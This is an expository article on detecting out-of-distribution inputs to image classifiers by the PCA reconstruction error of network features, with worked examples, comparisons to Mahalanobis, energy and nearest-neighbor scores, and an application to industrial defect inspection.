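# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by the subspace reconstruction error of a network's features, and its kernel extensions

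## Out-of-distribution detection from a network's internal features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognizing inputs that do not come from the distribution of a model's training data. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles will return one of its ten labels even for a photograph of a house number. An OOD detector should flag that photograph before anyone relies on the label. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the term to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016).

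Some detectors use only the classifier's outputs, while others use its internal features, which are the numbers the network computes before the output. The features of familiar inputs tend to lie near a low-dimensional subspace, so a detector can fit that subspace and flag a new input as possibly out-of-distribution if its features lie far from it. Kernel methods extend this approach from flat subspaces to curved surfaces.

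The widely used benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines a distribution as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the training distribution has almost none. For image classifiers, it reduces this to whether the image's label is one of the training classes. A car is therefore OOD for an animal classifier, while a blurry dog is in-distribution for a classifier trained on dogs, even though blurring changes the image's statistics. Most published tests follow this convention, so a score that reacts to blur can be counted as wrong.

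### Why a classifier can be confident about an unfamiliar input

A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these". The exponential also turns a modest difference between logits into near certainty. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the top class a probability of 88%, and a difference of 10 gives it 99.995%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its confidence (the probability of the top class) averaged 91%.

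Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from its training data. ReLU units replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies one linear function plus a constant in each. As almost any input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually stays inside a single region. Every logit then changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit, so confidence approaches 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because it requires unbounded inputs and pixel values have a fixed range. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative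 Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitably designed extra class removes the effect, but this changes the network.

The more common approach adds a detector on top of the classifier. The detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input and flags the input when $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold. Higher scores here mean more anomalous inputs, though many papers use the opposite sign. Practitioners usually set $\lambda$ so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, which requires no OOD data. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier papers report results from detectors whose other settings were tuned on the test samples, which makes those results too optimistic.

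### Features, layers and post-hoc detectors

A network processes an input in layers, and the vector it computes at a given layer is the input's feature at that layer. Out-of-distribution detectors most often use the feature from the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier's final linear layer. In ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, this feature has 512 numbers.

Earlier convolutional layers produce one grid per channel, and each cell describes one patch of the image. A detector needs a single vector, and the two usual ways to get one are flattening and average pooling. If a layer has 512 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, flattening writes out all 8,192 numbers in a row, while average pooling replaces each grid with its mean and leaves 512. Flattening preserves position, but the vector is so long that a table of all pairwise relations between its entries has about 67 million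 cells. Pooling takes less computation but discards position. The choice can change results considerably. Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, found that a rival detector's performance varied significantly with the amount of pooling.

Features hold information that the outputs lack. A final layer that maps 512 numbers to ten logits ignores at least 502 independent directions, so two feature vectors that differ only along those directions get the same logits and confidence. An unfamiliar input may stand out in those directions. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) make the related argument that training fits the output space too closely to the labels for it to characterize abnormal inputs well.

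A post-hoc detector works on a trained network without changing the network's parameters. The classifier's accuracy on in-distribution inputs therefore stays the same, and an operator can add the detector to a deployed system.

### How researchers measure a detector

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a random in-distribution one. Assigning scores at random gives an AUROC of 50% on average. Suppose three in-distribution images score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD images score 3 and 5. The OOD image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

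AUROC depends only on how a score ranks inputs, so a score can work for detection even if it is useless as a probability. The digit classifier that assigned 91% confidence to noise assigned higher confidence to real digits, and Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for telling the two apart by confidence alone.

FPR95 measures a detector at a single threshold, set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold, so lower is better. For example, if the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 in-distribution images and 300 of 1,000 OOD images, FPR95 is 30%. The abbreviation stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", where in-distribution inputs are the positive class. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their figure of almost the same name is the share of in-distribution inputs flagged as OOD at a threshold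 that catches 95% of OOD inputs. The two figures are not comparable, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

### The rival scores

Four other scores serve as the usual comparisons for reconstruction methods.

The softmax score, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class. A low score suggests that the input is OOD. Computing it requires only the classifier's ordinary output.

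*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) replaced softmax confidence with the energy of the logits $z_j$, $E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is higher for more anomalous inputs. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, whereas energy also reflects their overall size. In one example, an in-distribution image and an image of a house number received softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

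The Mahalanobis score, from Lee and colleagues, uses the training features to compute a mean for each class and one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It then measures the distance from a new feature to the nearest class mean, dividing the deviation along each direction by the spread in that direction. A small deviation therefore counts heavily in directions where the training features hardly vary.

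The nearest-neighbor score makes no assumption about the shape of the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) rescales every penultimate-layer feature vector to length one and stores those of the training set. It scores a new input by the distance from its feature vector to the $k$-th nearest stored one, with $k = 50$ in the main CIFAR-10 experiment.

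AUROC and FPR95 can rank scores differently. Liu and colleagues tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 against images of textures and found that energy improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%.

### The usual test sets

Researchers build a test by treating one dataset as familiar and another as OOD. The small-scale tests use classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which have ten and one hundred object classes respectively. Each dataset has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels. The OOD images often come from SVHN, a set of house-number digits, and LSUN, a set of scenes that experimenters crop or resize to fit. House numbers differ from CIFAR photographs in low-level statistics as well as in content. Zhang and colleagues therefore group SVHN under "far" OOD, and use CIFAR-100 as a harder "near" test for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The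 grouping depends on how distance is measured. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used a separate image-text model and put SVHN in the middle band for CIFAR classifiers.

The standard large-scale test comes from Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*. The familiar data are ImageNet-1K, about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Huang and Li chose OOD categories by hand to avoid overlap with those classes:

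| OOD set | What Huang and Li took from it | Images |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene concepts | 10,000 |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 |
| Textures | the whole set of textural patterns | 5,640 |

Good results on CIFAR do not carry over to this test. Huang and Li trained one architecture on growing subsets of ImageNet, and the FPR95 of the softmax score rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000. The ranking of methods also changes. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Sun and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score had a lower average FPR95 than softmax (37.94% against 57.67%), but in Huang and Li's ImageNet comparison its FPR95 was higher (81.69% against 76.96%).

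Hand selection also left mistakes. *In or Out?* (2023) reports that in-distribution objects in common ImageNet OOD test sets inflate the count of missed OOD inputs, and that many detectors work better than earlier results suggested. Its replacement set, NINCO, has 5,879 images in 64 classes, with every image checked by eye. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a larger set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images, also screened by people. Much of the literature on reconstruction scores still reports results on the older sets, so small differences between detectors in those results deserve little weight.

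### Variance, covariance and principal components

The variance of a quantity measures its spread and is the average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when they tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. For vectors with $d$ coordinates, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is a $d \times d$ table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of coordinates elsewhere.

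Four points in the plane are enough for an example: (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Their average is the origin. Each coordinate has variance (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5, and the covariance is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2, so

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 2 \\ 2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The points lie close to the rising diagonal. Principal component analysis (PCA) makes this observation precise by finding the direction along which the data vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those already found, and repeats this until it has $d$ directions. The variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top \Sigma u$. The directions PCA finds are eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are vectors that the matrix scales without turning. The scaling factor for each eigenvector, called its eigenvalue, equals the variance along that direction. In the example, the variance is 4.5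 along the diagonal and 0.5 across it, so the first direction accounts for 90% of the total variance of 5.

Dropping the low-variance directions compresses the data. The kept directions span the principal subspace, here a line, and the dropped ones span the residual subspace. The statistical software manual *The MVPMODEL Procedure*, from SAS, dates the method to Pearson in 1901, with later development by Hotelling in 1933.

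### From factory monitoring to deep features

A fifth point at (2, −2) would pass a check on each coordinate separately, since the first four points also reach 2 and −2. But it lies 2.83 units from the diagonal, four times as far as any of the others. This problem arises in quality control when several measurements on a product or process normally vary together and one observation does not follow the pattern.

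Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, gave statistical tests for this residual, the difference between an observation and its prediction from fewer than all of the principal components. One test is for a single observation and the other for a group. They assumed a known covariance matrix, which they considered reasonable for many quality-control applications, but a detector for neural networks has to estimate it from training features. Process engineers still use the residual, usually alongside Hotelling's $T^2$, which measures how far an observation lies from the center within the principal subspace (*Testing the PCA model*) and would be zero for the fifth point.

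A flat subspace fits data along a line or plane well, but fits a ring or spiral badly. In *Kernel PCA for novelty detection*, Hoffmann (2007) extended reconstruction error to curved data by measuring it after a nonlinear mapping. Hoffmann tested the method on synthetic two-dimensional shapes, handwritten digits and breast-cancer cell data, without using a deep network.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had also used reconstruction to detect OOD inputs. They trained an additional network component to rebuild the input and used the quality of the reconstruction as evidence, which beat their softmax baseline on some tasks. In their 2020 paper, Ndiour and colleagues at Intel Labs instead applied PCA and kernel PCA to the features of trained classifiers, which required no additional component. They tested two scores. One was the likelihood of the reduced feature under a fitted probability distribution. The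 other was the feature reconstruction error (FRE), the distance between the original feature and the point obtained by mapping its reduced version back to the feature space. *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2022) dropped the probability model and used only the reconstruction error. It also applied the linear version to photographs of manufactured goods to detect defective items.

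## Fitting a linear subspace and measuring the reconstruction error

The linear feature reconstruction error (FRE) requires the mean of the training features at one layer and a set of directions that spans their principal subspace. Finding both takes one pass of the training images through the network and one matrix decomposition. Scoring a new input then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

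### The fit, step by step

The operator picks a layer, runs all $N$ training images through the trained network, and records each image's feature $z_i$ at that layer as one vector of $d$ numbers, flattened or pooled if necessary. The operator then computes the mean feature and the covariance matrix:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$$

The principal directions are the eigenvectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$ of $\Sigma$, sorted from the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ to the smallest. The first $m$ form the columns of a $d \times m$ matrix $U$. These columns are orthonormal, so $U^\top U$ is the identity matrix.

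A new feature $z$ then goes through three operations:

$$y = U^\top(z-\mu), \qquad \hat z = \mu + Uy, \qquad \mathrm{FRE}(z) = \lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2$$

The vector $y$ is the reduced embedding, which has only $m$ entries, and $\hat z$ is its pre-image in the layer's original space. The score is the Euclidean distance between the feature and $\hat z$. Some detectors use the squared distance instead, as *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) does for industrial inspection. Squaring does not change the ranking of inputs, so AUROC and FPR95 stay the same.

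Software can also find the principal directions by singular value decomposition, which factorizes the matrix of training features without building $\Sigma$. *FRE* (Ndiour, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) computes PCA this way. Decomposing $\Sigma$ instead takes time that grows with the cube of $d$, so a flattened layer with 8,192 numbers takes about 4,000 times as much work as a pooled one with 512.

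After fitting, the detector only has to store $\mu$ and $U$, which take up 15,360 numbers for 512-dimensional features and 29 components. A nearest-neighbor detector that keeps the same layer's features for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images stores 25.6 million numbers.

Subtracting the mean is essential because the decomposition otherwise measures spread from the origin. If the four points from the earlier PCA example, which lie near the rising diagonal, are all moved by (10, −10), their variance is still 4.5 along that diagonal and 0.5 across it. But their average squared distance from the origin becomes 200.5 along the falling diagonal and stays 4.5 along the rising one. With one component to keep, the uncentered method would choose the falling diagonal, the direction in which the points vary least. The same problem can arise with real features. In a ResNet, each number in the penultimate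 feature is an average of ReLU outputs and can't be negative, so the mean lies away from the origin.

In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) center their features for this reason. Before centering, they rescale every feature to length one so that the error does not depend on the feature's original size. Plain FRE does not rescale features, which matters on large image classifiers.

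The number of training images limits the number of directions a fit can find. Turk and Pentland (1991), in *Eigenfaces for Recognition*, applied PCA to the pixels of face photographs and noted that $M$ images yield at most $M-1$ directions with any variance. Two points, for example, vary only along the line through them. They also used this limit to save computation. With 16 images of 16,384 pixels each, they could decompose a 16 × 16 matrix of inner products between images, instead of one with 16,384 rows, and then convert the result into the directions they needed.

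### How many components to keep

The usual rule keeps the smallest number of components that accounts for a chosen share $\tau$ of the total variance:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i \;\geq\; \tau\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

This rule also limits the mean squared FRE on the training features, because that mean equals the sum of the dropped eigenvalues. With $\tau = 99.5\%$, it is at most 0.5% of the total variance.

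How much this shortens the feature depends heavily on the layer. For three layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Ndiour and colleagues reported the rank of the matrix of training features (the number of independent directions those features span) and the number of components needed for 99.5% of the variance. The last column below is the dimension minus the number of components.

| Layer | Dimension | Rank | Components for 99.5% of variance | Residual dimensions |
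|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 512 | 85 | 29 | 483 |
| Middle of the three | 256 | 255 | 239 | 17 |
| Farthest from the output | 512 | 478 | 463 | 49 |

At the layer nearest the output, the matrix of training features is severely rank-deficient, meaning that its rank is far lower than its size would allow. The training features have no component in 427 of the 512 dimensions, so an input whose feature has a sizeable component there differs from every training image. Another 56 dimensions lie within the span of the training features but outside the 29 that the rule keeps, and they account for at most 0.5% of the variance. At the other two layers, the features nearly fill the space. The principal subspace takes up 93% of the dimensions at the middle layer and 90% at the layer farthest from the output, which leaves few directions in which a linear detector can identify unusual inputs.

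In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) attribute the low dimension of late-layer features to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in a classifier's training. The features of each class shrink toward their class mean, and the class means spread out symmetrically around the overall mean. Ten class means span at most nine dimensions around their overall mean, so a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 classifier would need only nine components. The ResNet-18 above needed 29, which suggests that its collapse was partial.

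Keeping too few components makes ordinary variation count as error, while keeping too many removes the directions in which OOD inputs could stand out. Between these extremes, the choice seems to matter little. Lendering and colleagues varied $\tau$ on two sets of photographs of manufactured items, MVTec-AD and VisA, fitting the subspace to one normal image per category. With 95% of the variance kept, AUROC was 98.0% on MVTec-AD and 92.2% on VisA. With 99%, it was 98.1% and 92.5%. With 100%, $U$ spans the whole space, so every feature equals its reconstruction and the score is only rounding error. AUROC then fell to 45.6% and 35.3%, worse than chance.

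*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports similar stability for a related detector that uses the residual subspace to adjust a covariance matrix. The detector's results on CIFAR classifiers changed little with the dimension of that subspace and were best at around 250. This supports the point only indirectly, because the detector is not plain FRE.

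In their 2020 experiments, Ndiour and colleagues tuned the share rather than using a fixed value. They did this with Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs that served as stand-in OOD data and appeared in none of the tests. Their search over settings was coarse, and they expected a finer one to improve the results. An operator without stand-in data can't tune the share this way, and may get somewhat worse results than the published ones.

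### One subspace for all classes or one for each

The fit described so far pools the training features of all classes into one global subspace. The alternative is to compute a separate mean and $U$ for each class. Ndiour and colleagues used per-class subspaces in their OOD tests because features often form well-separated clusters, which a single subspace describes poorly.

A small network trained on four classes of handwritten digits illustrates the problem. Its penultimate layer had only three units so that its features could be plotted. The four classes formed clusters of different shapes, and one spread mainly along a single axis that the others did not share.

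A single subspace fitted to all classes can miss outliers that per-class subspaces would detect. Suppose the features of one class have the form $(5, t, 0)$ and those of another $(-5, 0, t)$, where $t$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Each class lies on a line. With equal numbers from each class, the pooled features have variances of 25, 0.5 and 0.5 along the three axes. Two components account for 98.1% of the total variance, so the 99.5% rule keeps all three and every possible feature vector has an error of zero. With per-class subspaces, the point $(0, 0, 0)$, halfway between the classes, is 5 units from each line.

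A per-class detector also needs a rule for combining the errors from its subspaces. A natural choice is to take the smallest, since an in-distribution input has to fit only one class's subspace. This also gives an OOD input more subspaces it could fit, but each one usually has far fewer dimensions than the global subspace.

Per-class fitting requires class labels and enough images in each class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so by Turk and Pentland's limit a class subspace has at most 499 dimensions, even if the flattened layer has thousands. Ndiour and colleagues recommend the global version when classes have few images relative to the feature's dimension, or when labels are missing. When they used only 20% of the training data for the fit, AUROC fell by less than one percentage point in most cases, though it fell by more than five points in a few of their 2020 experiments.

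How much the class labels contribute also depends on the score. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) compares the usual Mahalanobis score, which uses one mean per class, with a version that ignores labels and uses a single mean and covariance. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, both reached an AUROC of 93.92%. This shows that a detector can ignore the class clusters without losing AUROC on a standard test. However, the comparison varied the means but not the subspaces, so it does not show how much labels contribute to FRE.

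Moghaddam and Pentland (1995), in *Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Detection*, considered the same choice for images of objects seen from several viewpoints. They kept one shared subspace rather than a separate one for each view, and described the clusters inside it with a mixture of Gaussian distributions. This handles well-separated clusters only because the detector also measures where a point falls within the subspace, which FRE does not do.

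### Why the reduced embedding is not enough

A detector could check only whether the reduced embedding $y$ resembles the embeddings of the training data. The likelihood score that Ndiour and colleagues tested alongside FRE in 2020 works this way. This takes less computation than working with the full feature, and a probability distribution is easier to fit in 29 dimensions than in 512.

Projecting a feature from 512 dimensions to 29 discards its position along 483 directions, so any two features that differ only along those directions get the same embedding. An OOD feature can therefore have the same embedding as a familiar input, however far apart the two are in the original space. Any score computed from the embedding alone must then be the same for both inputs, whether it is a likelihood, a distance to the nearest class mean, or the output of a second neural network trained on the embeddings.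 To tell the inputs apart, the detector has to use some of what the projection discarded. It can do this by mapping the embedding back to the original space and comparing the result with the original feature. Ndiour and colleagues introduced FRE to deal with this case, in which a detector using the likelihood score would accept an OOD input as familiar.

Turk and Pentland had made the same argument about photographs. Their system projected an image onto a "face space" spanned by a few principal components and identified the person from the resulting coordinates. They observed that many images that look nothing like a face share their coordinates with a real face. The system therefore also measured the distance from the image to face space, which gave four possible outcomes:

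| | Near a known person's coordinates | Far from all known coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| **Near face space** | a known person | an unknown person |
| **Far from face space** | not a face, though coordinates alone would suggest a match | not a face |

The argument proves that an embedding can hide an OOD input, but not that this happens often. How often depends on where real OOD features fall. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by splitting the Mahalanobis score by component, using the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The high-variance components, 1–9, detected many SVHN images, with an AUROC of 88.09%, but the low-variance components, 10–512, did better at 94.05%, slightly above the 93.92% for all 512 together.

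The same low-variance components are almost useless for classification. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a simple classifier on the first nine components, it reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all the components. With components 10–512, it reached only 20.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. Variance is a poor measure of how much information a direction holds about unfamiliar inputs, although Ndiour and colleagues treat variance as information when they describe the 29 components they kept as containing 99.5% of the information in the features.

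*Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) similarly found that the components with little variance in normal data were the ones crucial for detecting anomalies in images.

These results support using the residual subspace, but the first experiment does not show how much of the signal remains in the smaller residual subspace that FRE uses. Its cutoff of nine components was arbitrary, and those nine explained about 70% of the variance around the class means. A detector that keeps 99% or more of the variance would put many of components 10–512 into the principal subspace and ignore them.

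### Choosing one pre-image among many

Since many features share an embedding, mapping back has no unique answer. Every point of the form

$$\mu + Uy + r$$

projects to the same $y$, where $r$ is any vector in the residual subspace. For the ResNet-18 layer nearest the output, each embedding therefore has a 483-dimensional set of pre-images. The original feature itself always belongs to this set. A method free to choose any pre-image could return the original and report an error of zero for every input, so the score means nothing until a rule fixes the choice.

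The standard rule uses the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none. It gives the shortest of all the vectors that the matrix maps to a given result. When the columns of $U$ are perpendicular and have length one, the pseudo-inverse of $U^\top$ is $U$. Applying it sets $r$ to zero and gives $\hat z = \mu + Uy$, which is the only pre-image in the fitted subspace and the point of that subspace closest to the original feature. The rule suits OOD detection because it reconstructs the feature as if it had no residual component, and familiar features have almost none.

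Substituting this choice into the definition of FRE gives

$$z-\hat z = (I-UU^\top)(z-\mu)$$

The matrix $UU^\top$ projects a vector onto the principal subspace, and $I-UU^\top$ projects it onto the residual subspace. FRE is therefore the length of the centered feature's projection onto the residual subspace. Shen and colleagues describe its square as the part of the feature's energy (squared length) orthogonal to the principal subspace.

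Let $y_i = u_i^\top(z-\mu)$ be the coordinate of the centered feature along the $i$-th principal direction, now for all $d$ directions and not just the first $m$. Since the directions are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives the squared error in two equivalent forms, which Moghaddam and Pentland used for images:

$$\mathrm{FRE}(z)^2 = \sum_{i=m+1}^{d} y_i^2 = \lVert z-\mu\rVert^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i^2$$

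A detector can therefore compute the score without constructing the pre-image. With 29 components out of 512, it takes fewer operations to compute the 29 leading coordinates and subtract their squares from the total, but with 239 out of 256, it takes fewer to compute the 17 dropped coordinates directly. The pre-image is still useful for finding where in an image the error arises, because the difference $z-\hat z$ has one entry for every entry of the feature.

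For PCA, mapping the embedding back and measuring the residual are the same calculation, and the argument against relying on the embedding supports either description. This equivalence fails for nonlinear kernel methods, because an exact pre-image may not exist.

### An example with three features

Suppose a layer produces three numbers, the training features have mean zero, and the principal directions are the three axes, with variances 9, 4 and 0.01. The standard deviations along the axes are 3, 2 and 0.1. The first component accounts for 69.2% of the variance and the first two for 99.92%, so the 99.5% rule keeps two. A feature's reduced embedding is its first two coordinates, and its pre-image has those two coordinates and a zero for the third.

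The feature (3, 1, 0.1) is ordinary in every direction. Its embedding is (3, 1), its pre-image is (3, 1, 0), and its FRE is 0.1.

The feature (3, 1, 4) has the same embedding and pre-image, so a detector that used only the embedding would treat the two features identically. However, the FRE of (3, 1, 4) is 4, which is 40 times that of the other feature.

The feature (30, 1, 0.1) is ten typical deviations from the mean along the first axis, but its pre-image is (30, 1, 0), so its FRE is again 0.1 and the detector accepts it as in-distribution. This happens because a fitted subspace extends without limit in every direction it contains, and moving a feature along the subspace does not change its FRE.

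Keeping only one component would not solve this, because (30, 1, 0.1) and (3, 1, 0.1) would still get the same error. That error would rise to about 1.0, since the residual would now include ordinary variation along the second axis.

### How the Mahalanobis distance relates to the error

The Mahalanobis distance does register the missed feature. For a single mean and covariance matrix, Moghaddam and Pentland write its square as a sum over the principal directions, which separates into a part inside the principal subspace and a part outside it:

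$$D^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}}_{\text{inside}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{d}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}}_{\text{outside}}$$

Each term compares a squared deviation with the variance along that direction, so a familiar feature contributes 1 per direction on average. In three dimensions, $D^2$ therefore averages 3 for familiar inputs. The three features give:

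| Feature | Embedding | FRE | Inside part | Outside part | $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.1) | (3, 1) | 0.1 | 1.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| (3, 1, 4) | (3, 1) | 4 | 1.25 | 1,600 | 1,601.25 |
| (30, 1, 0.1) | (30, 1) | 0.1 | 100.25 | 1 | 101.25 |

The part inside the subspace is the $T^2$ statistic that process engineers monitor alongside the residual. FRE leaves this part out and replaces the part outside the subspace with a plain sum of squares, without dividing by the variances.

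Not dividing by the eigenvalues helps when the features are rank-deficient. At the ResNet-18 layer nearest the output, at least 427 of the eigenvalues are zero. The formula for $D^2$ would divide by zero, and tiny estimated eigenvalues would make it unstable. FRE avoids both problems because it only sums the squared coordinates.

Moghaddam and Pentland found a compromise that keeps both parts. They use the individual variances inside the subspace and a single average variance $\rho$ outside it:

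$$\hat D^2(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} + \frac{\mathrm{FRE}(z)^2}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{d-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{d}\lambda_i$$

They showed that for Gaussian data this value of $\rho$ brings the simplified distribution as close as possible to the full one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It also leaves the average distance of familiar data unchanged. In the three-dimensional example only one direction lies outside the subspace, so the formula is exact.

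To test it, they searched for the left eye in about 7,000 photographs of faces, using a five-dimensional subspace fitted to image pixels. The combined score had a better trade-off between detections and false alarms than the reconstruction error alone, and found up to 95% of the eyes. This is evidence that using position inside the subspace along with the reconstruction error can improve detection, although pixels around an eye may behave differently from deep features.

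Ndiour and colleagues likewise called FRE and their likelihood score, which depends only on the embedding, "complementary by design", and said they were working on a way to combine them.

The Mahalanobis distance is also less sensitive to deviations along high-variance directions. In the example, a deviation of 4 along the third axis adds 1,600 to $D^2$, while the same deviation along the first adds only 1.8. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) proposes that feature-based detectors miss some color changes in images because these changes shift the feature along high-variance directions. FRE would be more likely to miss such shifts, since it ignores deviations within the principal subspace.

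Ordinary Euclidean distance has the opposite problem. In the example, two familiar features can easily differ by 3 along the first axis, whereas a deviation of just 0.5 along the third is highly unusual. Peng and colleagues argue that nearest-neighbor detectors miss some unfamiliar inputs because large differences in the principal subspace outweigh small ones in the residual subspace. They therefore measure nearest-neighbor distances separately in the two subspaces, rescale each by its typical spread on familiar data, and add them with chosen weights.

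Separating the subspaces appears to help much more with some kinds of unfamiliar input than with others. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested against handwritten digits, it reduced FPR95 from 31.3% to 2.3%. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data, average FPR95 over seven OOD sets fell only from 57.1% to 54.6%, and FPR95 on textures rose from 11.9% to 15.9%.

### Equal weights within the residual subspace

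FRE weights all dropped directions equally. Lendering and colleagues describe a statistical model under which this is correct, in which each feature is a point in the subspace plus random noise with the same variance in every direction. The squared error then measures, up to a constant factor, how improbable the part of the feature outside the subspace is.

If the variances differ, equal weights lose information. Suppose two dropped directions have typical deviations of 0.1 and 0.01. The residuals (0.1, 0.1) and (0.14, 0.02) both have a length of 0.141, so they have the same FRE. Dividing each squared coordinate by its variance gives 101 for (0.1, 0.1) and about 6 for (0.14, 0.02). The first score is much larger because a deviation of 0.1 in the second direction is ten times the typical deviation.

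In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) found large differences of this kind in features of medical images. They reconstructed the features with an autoencoder, a small network trained to compress a vector and rebuild it, and then ran PCA on the residuals of familiar images. Fewer than a third of the directions contained over 90% of the residual variance. The OOD images they examined stood out mostly in the other directions, where their squared deviation, relative to that of familiar images, was 1.64 times as large as in the high-variance directions.

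They therefore replaced the length of the residual with its Mahalanobis distance. The average AUROC over five tests on tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin lesions rose from 81.56% with the autoencoder's plain error to 86.01%. An unweighted linear PCA residual reached 85.03%, only about one percentage point less.

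## Finding defects in manufactured goods with the linear score

In defect inspection, a camera photographs each item on a production line and a detector flags the ones that look wrong. The in-distribution data are images of defect-free items, so an image of a defective item is OOD.

The linear score suits this task because fitting a subspace requires only photographs of good items. A factory can take these easily, but it can't collect examples of every possible fault because defects are rare and unpredictable. The operator can also fit a separate subspace for each type of product, which avoids the problem of class clusters. A few hundred photographs are too few to train a large network from scratch, but a network trained on ImageNet can supply the features, so the photographs are needed only for the PCA fit.

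An alternative is to train an autoencoder to rebuild the photographs themselves. Ndiour and colleagues prefer to reconstruct features because autoencoders sometimes learn to rebuild the defects too. Autoencoders can also be sensitive to blur and noise, and so reject good items.

### The 2022 experiments

The main test was MVTec AD, a dataset that MVTec Software published in 2019. According to *A Review of Benchmarks for Visual Defect Detection in the Manufacturing Industry* (2023), it has 3,629 training images and 1,725 test images in 15 categories, including carpet, leather, screws and transistors. Every training image shows an item without defects. *ISSTAD* (2023) reports between 60 and 391 training images per category.

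Ndiour and colleagues took features from one layer of EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and fitted PCA to those of the defect-free images. They scored each test image by its FRE. AUROC averaged 98.4% over the 15 categories, compared with 99.1% for PatchCore, the best of the other methods they listed. PatchCore stores features of small patches from the training images, keeping only some of them to save memory, and scores each new patch by its distance to the nearest stored one. FRE did better on carpet, wood and capsules, tied on leather and bottles, and did worse on the other ten categories. On a second dataset, of magnetic tile surfaces, FRE reached 99.2% and PatchCore 97.9%.

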